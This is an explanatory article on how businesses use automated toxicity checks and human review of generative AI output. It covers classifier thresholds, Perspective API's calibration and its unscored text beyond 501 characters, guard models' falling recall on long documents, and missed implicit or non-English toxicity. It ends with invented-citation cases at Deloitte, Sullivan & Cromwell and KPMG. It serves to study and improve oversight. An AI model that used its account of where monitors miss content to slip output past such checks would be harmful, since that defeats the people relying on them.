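# Human review of generative AI outputs and over-reliance on automated toxicity checks

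## What are toxicity checks and human review, and where do businesses use them?

A toxicity check is software that scores or labels a text for toxicity, meaning rude, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive content, and may block text that scores too high. Businesses run these checks on text from generative AI before an employee or a customer sees it. In human review, a person examines an AI output and can correct or reject it. Businesses often use both in the same process, one after the other. While the check scores the language, a reviewer can also ask whether the text is true, complete and fair. The worry is that people may ask these questions less when a text has passed the check.

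Businesses now generate a lot of this kind of text. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, and 47 percent said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*). At the British bank NatWest Group, for example, *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* credits automated call summaries and simplified complaint responses with saving more than 70,000 hours in the retail business. The bank also uses AI models to help sort complaints into categories and draft letters to customers.

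A reviewer can tell whether a letter is polite by reading it, but can't tell whether a call summary is right without checking it against the call. The summary is an example of AI-generated analysis, meaning any summary, report, forecast or recommendation that a model has drawn from data or documents.

### From prompt to use

*Follow the Response Journey*, a training unit from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, follows an output from prompt to human review. In its example, a fictional customer-service agent called Jessica is helping a customer who is having trouble upgrading a credit card. The software fills in a prompt template with the customer's records and relevant help articles, masks the personal details, and sends the prompt to a large language model, in this case one from OpenAI. The model returns a draft reply, which the toxicity check scores. The software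 then restores the customer's name and other details and shows the draft to Jessica, who can accept it as it stands, edit it or ignore it.

Because of the order of the steps, the text Jessica reads is not quite the text that the check scored. The two can differ by more than a few names. Bhonsle (2024), who designed Salesforce's system for recording these steps, explains in *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* that an application may translate the model's response, or split it into several, before showing it to a user who does not know that the original was different.

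Salesforce's toxicity check combines a rule-based profanity filter with a classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) that it trained on more than 2.3 million texts. A language model trained or instructed to classify another model's inputs or outputs is generally called a guard model. Salesforce's classifier covers hate, attacks on a person's identity, violence, physical harm, sexual content and profanity, though other Salesforce pages list five or eight categories. None of these six categories concerns accuracy. AWS Labs' *Output Safety and Content Filtering*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, treats fact checking as a separate layer, in which another model compares the text with verified sources.

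Developers who use Salesforce's programming interface get the toxicity check by default. According to Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API*, the generated text comes back with a yes-or-no field named "isDetected" and a list of categories, each scored from 0 to 1. A higher score means that the text is more likely to be toxic. In Salesforce's sample, a story set in San Diego has "isDetected" set to false and scores of 0 for profanity and violence. A value of true indicates high confidence that the text contains toxic language, but false means only that the model did not detect any, and Salesforce states that the text may still be toxic.

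These scores do not block text by themselves, and Salesforce leaves developers and customers to decide what to do about a high one. Other companies' software acts on the result automatically. Microsoft's Azure service rates the severity of text as safe, low, medium or high for each of several kinds of harm, and by default it blocks text rated medium or high. The application then receives an error that names the kind of harm. Automation Anywhere, whose software automates office tasks, halts the whole automated process if a prompt or response exceeds the configured toxicity level.

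Each design has a threshold, the score above which a toxicity check flags a text. A text that the check does not flag passes. Depending on the firm, a text that passes may go to someone like Jessica or straight to a customer.

The system can keep a record of each exchange. Bhonsle lists the prompt, the response, the yes-or-no toxicity result, the score in each category, and whether the user accepted the text, edited it or asked for another. Users can also add a thumbs up or down. A firm can use these records to count how often its staff accept AI text unchanged, but not to tell whether they checked it carefully first. The records also depend on a data collection setting. Tableau's *Step 3*, a set-up guide for another Salesforce product, tells administrators to turn it on if they want to save feedback and audit data, and Salesforce notes that reports will show a gap for any period when it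 was off.

### Where to put the threshold

A toxicity check can pass a toxic text (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as six invented replies to customers show.

| Draft reply | Toxic? | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apology | No | 0.05 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
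| Sneer at the customer's intelligence | Yes | 0.30 | Pass (false negative) | Pass (false negative) | Flag |
| Reply that quotes the customer's own swearing | No | 0.45 | Pass | Pass | Flag (false positive) |
| Insult without swearing | Yes | 0.60 | Pass (false negative) | Flag | Flag |
| Reply that repeats a threat the customer reported | No | 0.70 | Pass | Flag (false positive) | Flag (false positive) |
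| Abuse with swearing | Yes | 0.95 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

At a threshold of 0.8, the check lets through two toxic replies and stops no harmless ones. At 0.5, it lets through one toxic reply and stops one harmless one. At 0.2, it stops all the toxic replies and two harmless ones. No threshold gets all six right, because the sneer scores lower than the harmless reply about the threat. Changing the threshold only changes which errors the firm accepts, so avoiding them all would require a better check.

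People inside one firm may want different settings. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Toxicity Detection*, an entry in a catalogue of testing techniques, stakeholders often disagree about the acceptable balance between false positives and false negatives. The disagreement is likely to be lopsided, because people complain when a false positive interrupts their work, while the firm hears of a false negative only if a reader notices it. Vendors' defaults do not settle which setting a firm should use. Microsoft filters medium and high severity content and lets low severity through. Bhonsle uses a cut-off of 0.8 in a sample search for violent responses, but only to demonstrate the search tool, not to recommend a threshold.

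### Who reads what

"Human in the loop" is the usual, though loose, term for having a person involved. Salesforce's *Use Human-in-the-Loop Practices in Your Business* defines it as the need for human interaction, intervention and judgement to control or change the outcome of a process. This definition covers at least three arrangements, which differ a good deal in what the person sees.

The most demanding form of human review is checking every output before use. Jessica works this way, reviewing each reply before it is sent. Some regulators have long required similar review of text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers in the United States. Under the rule described in its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), a qualified senior employee must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with the regulator.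 The rule exempts some messages, including those that neither make a financial recommendation nor promote a product or service. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), FINRA proposes in the notice to replace approval before use with supervision in proportion to risk.

It is cheaper to review only flagged outputs. The firm uses whatever passes the check and sends the rest to a person. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a review service that works this way, though it isn't specific to toxicity. The customer sets a confidence threshold, and the service sends reviewers only the predictions in which the model's confidence is below that threshold. (AWS's *Use Cases and Examples Using Amazon A2I* states that the service no longer takes new customers.) When a toxicity score triggers review, reviewers see the texts that the check rightly flagged and its false positives. They never see its false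 negatives, and they see texts whose faults are unrelated to toxicity only if those texts happen to score high anyway.

Finally, a firm can send its texts out and have someone read a sample later. Random selection matters because texts that passed the automated check are then as likely to be read as any others. The service from AWS could also pick outputs at random, which the company recommends for auditing a model. A firm needs records to do this, and FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that brokers consider storing logs of prompts and outputs alongside regular human checks. The sample lets the firm estimate how often its texts are wrong, but the review comes too late to help customers who have already received a bad one.

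Whether businesses use human review depends largely on the resources it takes. The Alan Turing Institute warns that it takes a lot of resources and may not scale to high volumes or to text that has to appear in real time. IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows* reports an earlier McKinsey survey, from 2025, in which 27 percent of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its content before use. A similar share said that people checked 20 percent or less. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely to say that all content was reviewed.

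Those answers describe what organisations do, and individual habits look less careful. Salesforce cites a global study in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56 percent admitted mistakes in their work because of it. Both figures are self-reported, so neither measures how much reviewing takes place. The organisational and individual answers can both be true, since a firm can require review of all output and still employ people who approve it without reading it.

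Companies that sell toxicity checks generally do not tell customers to skip human review. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* recommends that, in most uses, a person check each response for accuracy, bias and toxicity before sharing it. It also holds the business ultimately responsible for what it sends.

### A summary of 2,000 complaints

An imaginary bank has a model summarise the 2,000 complaints it received last quarter for a management meeting. The summary is a page long and well written. It passes the toxicity check with a score of 0.02, far below any threshold the bank would consider.

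It is also a bad summary. According to its opening paragraph, complaints about card payments fell over the quarter, but they actually rose from 140 in the first month to 210 in the third. It omits a customer's complaint that the bank's app had shown her another person's statements, which was probably the one complaint among 2,000 that management most needed to hear about. It also includes a kindly remark that older customers naturally find technology difficult and mainly want reassurance, although most of them had complained about a fee.

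A low toxicity score was correct for the passages with the false trend and the missing complaint, because the check tests for abusive language and they contained none. The remark about older customers is harder to classify. Microsoft includes stereotypes in its definition of low-severity content, which its default setting allows. Its example of medium severity is a crude statement that old people should not be hired, especially to work with computers. The pass is a false negative if the bank counts polite stereotypes as toxic. Under a narrower definition the pass is correct, but the remark is still unfair to the customers.

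Now a manager opens the summary and sees that it passed. Researchers and practitioners have three easily confused terms for what may go wrong next.

Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated system's result, including the absence of a warning, over other evidence. The manager remembers several angry calls about card payments from the last month of the quarter, but she sets them aside because the summary shows a fall and no system gave a warning.

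Complacency means checking less than the risk warrants because an automated system seems reliable. For example, a reviewer who used to compare twenty complaints with the summary might stop opening any after a year without trouble. Training can encourage this. Salesforce's comes close when it describes Jessica as nervous about AI-generated replies, then assures learners that "she doesn't need to worry" because the company's safeguards address the problem.

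Over-reliance means acting on an automated result when it is wrong or does not apply. The bank moves staff away from card payments because of the summary, and someone defends the decision by saying that the document passed the checks. The pass was accurate, but it had no bearing on whether complaints were rising. The manager would have been just as negligent if the summary had happened to be right about the trend, but nobody would have had reason to notice.

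## What does a toxicity score measure, and which toxic text does it miss?

The imaginary bank's summary passed the toxicity check with a score of 0.02. How useful that score is depends on how the developer built the check, and most vendors publish little about that. Perspective API is the best documented exception. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free service to help websites moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that use or study it.

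Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it to help evaluate their generative AI models' output and remove harmful text from training data, according to Jigsaw's engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman, in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason, and rules out direct help with migration. A firm that has set a threshold on Perspective's scores can't reuse it with another tool, because two classifiers can score the same text quite differently. After the closure, the firm also won't be able to rescore its old texts with Perspective for comparison.

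### From labelled comments to a score

To build a classifier of this kind, people label a large number of comments as toxic or not, and the developer trains a model to predict the labels from the text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes one trained at DeepMind. The model was trained to predict the fraction of raters who had called each comment toxic, so the target for a comment that three raters in ten found toxic was 0.3. Given a new text, the trained model produces a number between 0 and 1. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, describes the score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic.

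Toxicity classifiers score text by its similarity to old comments, which explains some odd results. According to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Detoxify, a set of open-source classifiers, gave "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.7 percent, but only 0.05 percent without the word "stupid". In a Jigsaw presentation hosted by Data Council, a naively trained model gave a score of 0.82 to an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today. Words like "gay" appear more often in toxic training comments than in harmless ones, so a model can learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

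The labels also depend on what the developer asked people to look for. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters required only one of these two conditions, so a rater could call a comment toxic because it was rude or because it might drive people away. A rude joke that kept everyone in the conversation would therefore count as toxic in the training data but not under the published definition.

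The second condition is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, which suggests that toxicity can keep readers as well as repel them. The condition is also hard to apply to a complaint summary, because a summary isn't a discussion that anyone could leave.

Perspective's score doesn't take into account who wrote a text, who will read it or what came before. "We have your address on file" gets the same score in a routine delivery notice as in a reply to a customer who has just accused the firm's debt collectors of harassment, where it would be menacing. The lack of context also causes false positives, such as when a reply quotes a customer's swearing.

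### Why 0.8 is not an 80 percent chance of harm

Researchers disagree about whether a toxicity score between 0 and 1 is a probability. Welbl and colleagues treat it as one and describe Perspective's scores as calibrated, which would mean that about 70 percent of the texts that score 0.7 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading, citing Jigsaw's technical documentation, which states that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic and half harmless. Hardly any business produces text in those proportions.

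The chance that a text with a given score is toxic depends heavily on how common toxic texts are. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80 percent chance of toxicity in an even mix of toxic and harmless texts. Toxic texts at that score would outnumber harmless ones by four to one. If only one in every 100 of a firm's texts is toxic, there are 99 harmless texts for each toxic one, so the odds at the same score fall from 4:1 to 4:99, a chance of about 4 percent. For a score *s* and a true share of toxic texts *b*, the chance is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

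| Share of the firm's texts that are toxic | Chance that a text scoring 0.8 is toxic | Chance that a text scoring 0.02 is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 2% |
| 10% | 31% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.02% |

The formula behind the last column assumes that the bank's toxic documents score as toxic comments in the reference set did. Under that assumption, if one in 100 of the bank's documents is toxic, a document that scores 0.02 has about one chance in 5,000 of being toxic. But if polite stereotypes about older customers usually score 0.02, the formula can't be used to estimate how many of them get through.

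In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) compared Perspective scores with people's judgements. They sampled 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election, 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores. If the scores had been probabilities, about 500 of these tweets would have been toxic. Five trained annotators, who did not see the scores, each judged between 12 and 103 of them toxic. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2 that a tweet was toxic.

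Perspective still ranked the tweets well. Given one toxic and one harmless tweet from the sample, it would score the toxic one higher about 90 percent of the time. A firm can therefore use such scores to decide what to read first, even if it can't treat them as probabilities. To find out what a score of 0.8 means for its own text, it could use the method of Vidgen and colleagues, who drew tweets evenly across the range of scores, had people label them, and fitted a curve that converts scores into probabilities. On tweets held back for testing, the conversion reduced the average squared error of the predictions from 0.25 to 0.06.

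A higher score means the classifier is more certain that a text is toxic, so, as Welbl and colleagues note, a text scored 0.7 is not more severely toxic than one scored 0.5. Common swearing can score higher than a veiled threat. Microsoft's service rates severity instead, so a firm that uses both kinds of tool shouldn't put their results on one scale.

### One score for a long report

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit not mentioned in its published documentation. Hartmann and colleagues credit Talas and Hutchings (2023) with discovering it. That length will often be enough for the comments Jigsaw had in mind, but it covers only about the first 80 words of a business document.

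A ten-page report of 5,000 words has roughly 30,000 characters, so a score from Perspective would cover less than 2 percent of it. An insult on page two would not affect the score. In the bank's summary, the check would have scored most of the opening paragraph, with its false claim about card payments, but probably not the remark about older customers. A record that gives one score for the whole document doesn't show that most of the text went unscored.

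The firm can split the report into 60 pieces and score each one, but this creates 60 chances of a false positive. If the check wrongly flags one harmless piece in 100, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one piece in about 45 percent of harmless reports. Raising the threshold would reduce these false positives but increase false negatives. The firm also has to use the highest score, because an average over 60 pieces would hide a single abusive paragraph.

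### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded language change, but users could not choose which version scored their text, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of retraining on scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models will continue them in a toxic way. Its creators had scored the openings before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023.

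The paper reports 49 percent fewer prompts scoring above 0.5, the set's cut-off for toxicity, but the drop is 46 percent based on its counts of 21,744 before and 11,676 after. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

Some of this fall may come from how the creators built the dataset. They chose equal numbers of sentences from four bands of scores, so high-scoring text was much more common than on the web. Texts chosen for a high score tend to score lower when rescored with a changed tool, so the number of texts flagged at an ordinary firm might have fallen by less.

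The effect on comparisons between models is harder to dismiss. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, had stored toxicity results for 37 language models over less than six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs, the results of 13 models changed on the main measure. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its text was the same.

A firm that tracks its monthly rate of flags has the same problem. If the rate halves, its AI may have improved, or the vendor may have updated the check. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed control set and rescore it regularly, which would work just as well in a business. This will still be useful after Perspective closes because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service offers its current model under a name ending in "latest", and OpenAI may change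 the model behind that name.

### When the flags are wrong

Many results in this field are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the check flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either measure is low, so a check can't get a good F1 by flagging everything.

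Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Gervais and colleagues (2025) that compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of political incivility. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A check with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.5 would have that F1. It would miss half of the uncivil tweets, and three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

Jigsaw trained Perspective to detect something slightly different from incivility, so the study is a harsh test. It is still a warning for businesses, whose documents are often closer to a politician's careful prose than to a comment thread. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) also found Perspective inadequate for measuring incivility in news. Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw published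 a lot about it, so closed competitors may be no better.

The best known evidence on AI-written text is a 2021 study by Welbl and colleagues. They tried three ways of making a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, small by today's standards, less toxic. They removed high-scoring documents from its training data, used a second classifier to choose among several candidate outputs, and steered the model away from toxic text as it generated each word. By Perspective's scores, combining these methods reduced the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 attempts, starting from a harmless prompt, from 44 percent to 1 percent.

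The researchers then had a pool of 49 annotators rate 300 samples from each version of the model, with at least three people rating each sample. Because high scores had become rare, they included extra high-scoring texts and corrected for this in the averages. The annotators agreed that the treated models were less toxic, but after the strongest treatments, they judged most of the texts that Perspective rated as likely toxic to be false positives. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2 percent of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

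This is what we would expect from the even split. As a developer removes toxic text, harmless text that resembles it makes up a growing share of what still scores high. Developers now put much more work into making their models polite, so when a firm checks ordinary business text, many of the flags are probably false positives. How many is uncertain, because the checks have also changed since 2021.

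### Guard models and general language models

Guard models now do much of the work that Perspective once did. The firm or the vendor supplies a policy listing the kinds of content to detect, along with the text and often the request that produced it. Most guard models generate their verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". To choose that word, the model computes a number for each possible next word, and it flags the text if the number for "unsafe" is higher than the number for "safe". Some guard models also name the kind of harm. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese developer Qwen, has a third verdict, "controversial", for text that one firm might accept and another might not.

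This design deals with part of the context problem because a guard model can consider the customer's message when it classifies the reply. It also lets a firm write its own definition of toxicity, so the bank could, for example, count polite stereotypes about age as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the result then depends on who wrote the policy, and that firms may track changes to a prompt no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to its model.

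The best guard models do well on standard tests. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, compared several on five sets of harmful and harmless prompts. Average F1, out of 100, was 89.4 for PolyGuard, 88.0 for WildGuard, 82.5 for Llama Guard 4 and 69.6 for ShieldGemma. Their own model, GLiGuard, scored 87.7. It has 0.3 billion parameters, while the others have 7 to 27 billion, and it saves time by scoring all the labels at once instead of generating words. These averages do not show how often a guard model would catch an insult in a report, because the tests used requests from users and "harmful" covers far more than toxicity.

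Guard models have no 501-character limit, but Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found in *LongGuard* that these models still miss much more in long documents. The researchers placed unsafe passages, some of them toxic, in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to about 32,000 words. Across 15 configurations, the share of unsafe texts caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average. Results differed greatly between models, as these five show.

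| Guard model | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict setting) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | under 1% |

An ordinary length for a business report is 4,000 words. At that length, the first three models had lost little of their recall, but WildGuard missed most of the unsafe passages, although it did nearly as well as PolyGuard on Zaratiana and colleagues' prompts. PolyGuard's high recall came with false positives, as it wrongly flagged about a third of the safe texts at 250 words.

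Chen and colleagues traced most of the decline to dilution, meaning that an unsafe passage has less effect on the verdict when more harmless text surrounds it. Average recall fell from 85 to 68 percent when they filled the long documents with copies of the unsafe passage, and from 76 to 25 percent when they filled them with harmless text. Splitting documents into chunks raises the unsafe share of at least one chunk. Together with settings chosen by length, it improved the average result of six guard models by 22 percent. Businesses ask AI to write long, mostly unobjectionable documents, so this is worth testing before a firm relies on a single verdict for a whole report.

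Firms can also use a general language model to check for toxicity, giving it instructions instead of special training. Such models may return only a label. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), for instance, GPT-5.1 gave each post a category but no continuous score, so users have no threshold to adjust.

Language models vary widely in how accurately they classify harmful conversations. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 of them on sorting 2,123 conversations between people and Replika, an AI companion app, into eight kinds of harm or none. The weakest, Llama-3-8B, was right 26 percent of the time. GPT-4o was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Strong models could detect explicit harm but had trouble with manipulation and flagged too many harmless conversations.

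The results may make the models look better than they are. A human annotator's first labels agreed only moderately with the models' combined answers, and the annotator then revised the labels with access to those answers. Ren and colleagues also drew the test from conversations that several models had already flagged, so it excluded harmful conversations that all the models had missed.

### Polite, coded and non-English toxicity

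The bank's remark about older customers is an example of implicit toxicity, which demeans people without rude words. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) gives a workplace example, translated from Chinese, in which the speaker says a woman was promoted so fast that she must be good at communicating with male bosses. A reader has to know what the speaker is hinting at to see the insult, because none of the words are offensive.

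For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, although OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the rest. The services often relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate, so they too often flagged harmless text about those groups, reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. A firm that lowered its threshold to catch coded insults could therefore block more harmless text, such as a diversity report.

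Some reassuring figures on implicit toxicity come from tests that are poor at detecting it. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used prompts designed to elicit implicit hate, such as claims that a group is poor because it doesn't value education. Perspective rated 98.5 percent of an old model's continuations as safe when a method for reducing toxicity was in place. Because Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, the figure could reflect safe text, missed toxicity or some of each.

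Newer tools appear to have narrowed the gap for hate speech written by AI. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's omni-moderation reached an F1 of 0.891, compared with 0.824 for its older text-moderation model. Two open classifiers, TweetHate and BERT-HateXplain, scored 0.824 and 0.725. But GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, supplied the labels used as correct answers, and the researchers think this probably helped omni-moderation. The older OpenAI tool may have had some of the same advantage, so the improvement between OpenAI's two tools is more credible than omni-moderation's lead over other developers' tools.

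Human labels would not settle every case. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way about 85 percent of comments. An F1 of 0.89 therefore measures agreement with one set of labels, and a firm's customers might label the same comments differently.

Toxicity scores for text in languages other than English are sometimes too low and sometimes too high. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites a finding by Ghosh and colleagues (2021) that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, even though it supports Hindi. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would catch the insult in English but miss it in Hindi. German text got higher toxicity scores than comparable text in other languages.

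The choice of language still matters with more recent models. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, GPT-4 did best on the English datasets, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate on the Chinese ones. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, still find uneven coverage of languages, definitions of harm that vary between cultures, and tests too different to compare easily. Mixing languages or changing spellings can also weaken a model's safeguards.

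A vendor's overall accuracy figure is therefore little help to a bank that writes to customers in English, Hindi and German. The bank would need results for each language, tested on letters like its own. It would also need to know whether the software translates a letter after scoring it.

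## What else can be wrong with a business document that passes?

The false trend and the missing complaint in the bank's summary are examples of two kinds of failure that a toxicity check does not test for. The table lists these and five others, each with an example from the imaginary bank.

| Failure | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A footnote cites a regulator's report that does not exist | A search for the report in the regulator's own catalogue |
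| Wrong figure | Card complaints "fell", when they rose from 140 to 210 | A count from the complaints database |
| Omission | Nothing about the customer who saw another person's statements | The complaints themselves |
| Unsupported causal claim | "The new app caused the rise in card complaints" | Complaint rates among customers who never installed the app |
| One-sided framing | Every quotation about branch closures comes from a satisfied customer | A tally of the opinions in all the complaints about closures |
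| Disclosure of confidential data | A customer's name and balance, in a document for an outside contractor | The distribution list, and the rules on what each recipient may see |
| Answer outside the intended use | A summarising tool adds advice on whether the bank owes compensation | The request, and the bank's description of what the tool is for |

Almost all of this evidence lies outside the document. A reader may suspect that a source is invented because its title sounds odd, but has to look for the report to be sure. An omission gives no grounds for suspicion, so the manager could read the summary ten times without learning about the customer's statements.

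Wrong figures can be hard to confirm. If the manager counts 195 card complaints in the third month and the model's figure is 210, the model may have miscounted, or it may have used the date the bank received each complaint while she used the date the bank closed it. She needs to know how the model selected the complaints as well as how many there were.

A causal claim can be wrong even when every figure is right. Suppose the bank launched its app in the second month and card complaints rose in the third. If complaints rose just as much among customers without the app, something else probably caused the increase.

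A document can be true, complete and fair and still disclose confidential data. Whether a customer's name belongs in it depends on who will receive it. Masking names in the prompt doesn't keep them out of the draft, because software like Salesforce's restores them before an employee sees it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published Deloitte's 237-page report in July 2025.

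Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors because he knew the field. The report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book he had never heard of on a subject outside her expertise. In *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Paoli (2025) quotes him as concluding that the book was either an AI hallucination (made up by a model) or "the world's best kept secret". Rudge alerted journalists, who asked the department about it on 22 August.

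Their enquiry, included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025), lists two invented books attributed to Crawford, one of which the report cited on five pages. It also lists an invented article attributed to another academic and a real article by Terry Carney that the report cited under a false title. Deloitte had cited Carney in support of modular software design, but according to the enquiry, the article argues against imposing excessive conditions. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

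Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to Australia's finance department. Near the end of the project, its staff had used generative AI to shorten an existing summary of a court case, and to complete and format the citations from a list of sources. Both tasks look clerical, which may be why the results didn't get the scrutiny that new research would. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. It complained that Deloitte never told it AI had caused the errors, although Deloitte's letter implied that the department had been told.

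Deloitte gave two accounts of its review. Its September letter said that staff had reviewed the AI output before using it and had corrected some errors but missed others. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), sent in October, its chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both could be true if someone read the output but didn't compare it with the source materials, a step Deloitte's training required. The case is good evidence that a review failed, but because the letters don't say who reviewed the text or how, it is weak evidence about why.

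Deloitte refunded the final instalment, A$97,587.11, after the department demanded it back. The firm reviewed the report more fully and found further errors. It corrected the citations and the court summary, and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That is plausible if Deloitte used AI only at the end, to write the report, but correcting the title of Carney's article would not make the article support modular software. The finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place among its approved suppliers in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

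One of the tools, MyAssist, used OpenAI's models in Microsoft's Azure service, which filters harmful content by default. Unless Deloitte had changed the settings, any invented references in MyAssist's output had already passed a toxicity check, and the check was right to pass them because an invented reference isn't toxic.

### A court filing and a marketing report

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had much stricter rules on paper. On 9 April 2026, it filed an emergency motion with a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed errors and told Sullivan & Cromwell, which apologised to the judge nine days later.

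The apology, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), lists corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion. Some fix page numbers, but others are more serious. One removes a statement that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a court grant relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without hearing the other side. The firm attributed some errors to AI and others at least partly to people.

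The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the training includes the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The people who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy. The firm's general process for reviewing legal citations also failed to catch the errors. This second failure is more worrying because the process was meant to catch such errors.

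Such errors are common in courts. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, reports that a database of them grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many entries involve small firms or people representing themselves. Some of the growth may reflect lawyers and judges looking harder, so it doesn't measure how fast the error rate is rising.

The third case is a report that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published in October 2025 on how businesses use AI. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells a tool for detecting false citations, but the Financial Times checked several of the report's claims with the organisations concerned. In its article, republished by Swissinfo as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits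 of . . . AI*, the bank UBS called the statements about it "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed what KPMG had written about them.

KPMG wrote that the health service in Greater Manchester used AI agents to predict hospital readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals. The footnote led to a real press release, but it was about an AI tool for lung cancer and mentioned no agents doing any of this. Anyone who opened the press release could have caught the error.

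KPMG withdrew the report from websites and began an investigation. It told the Financial Times that it expects its people to validate content and verify sources, but that policy does not establish whether anyone reviewed this report.

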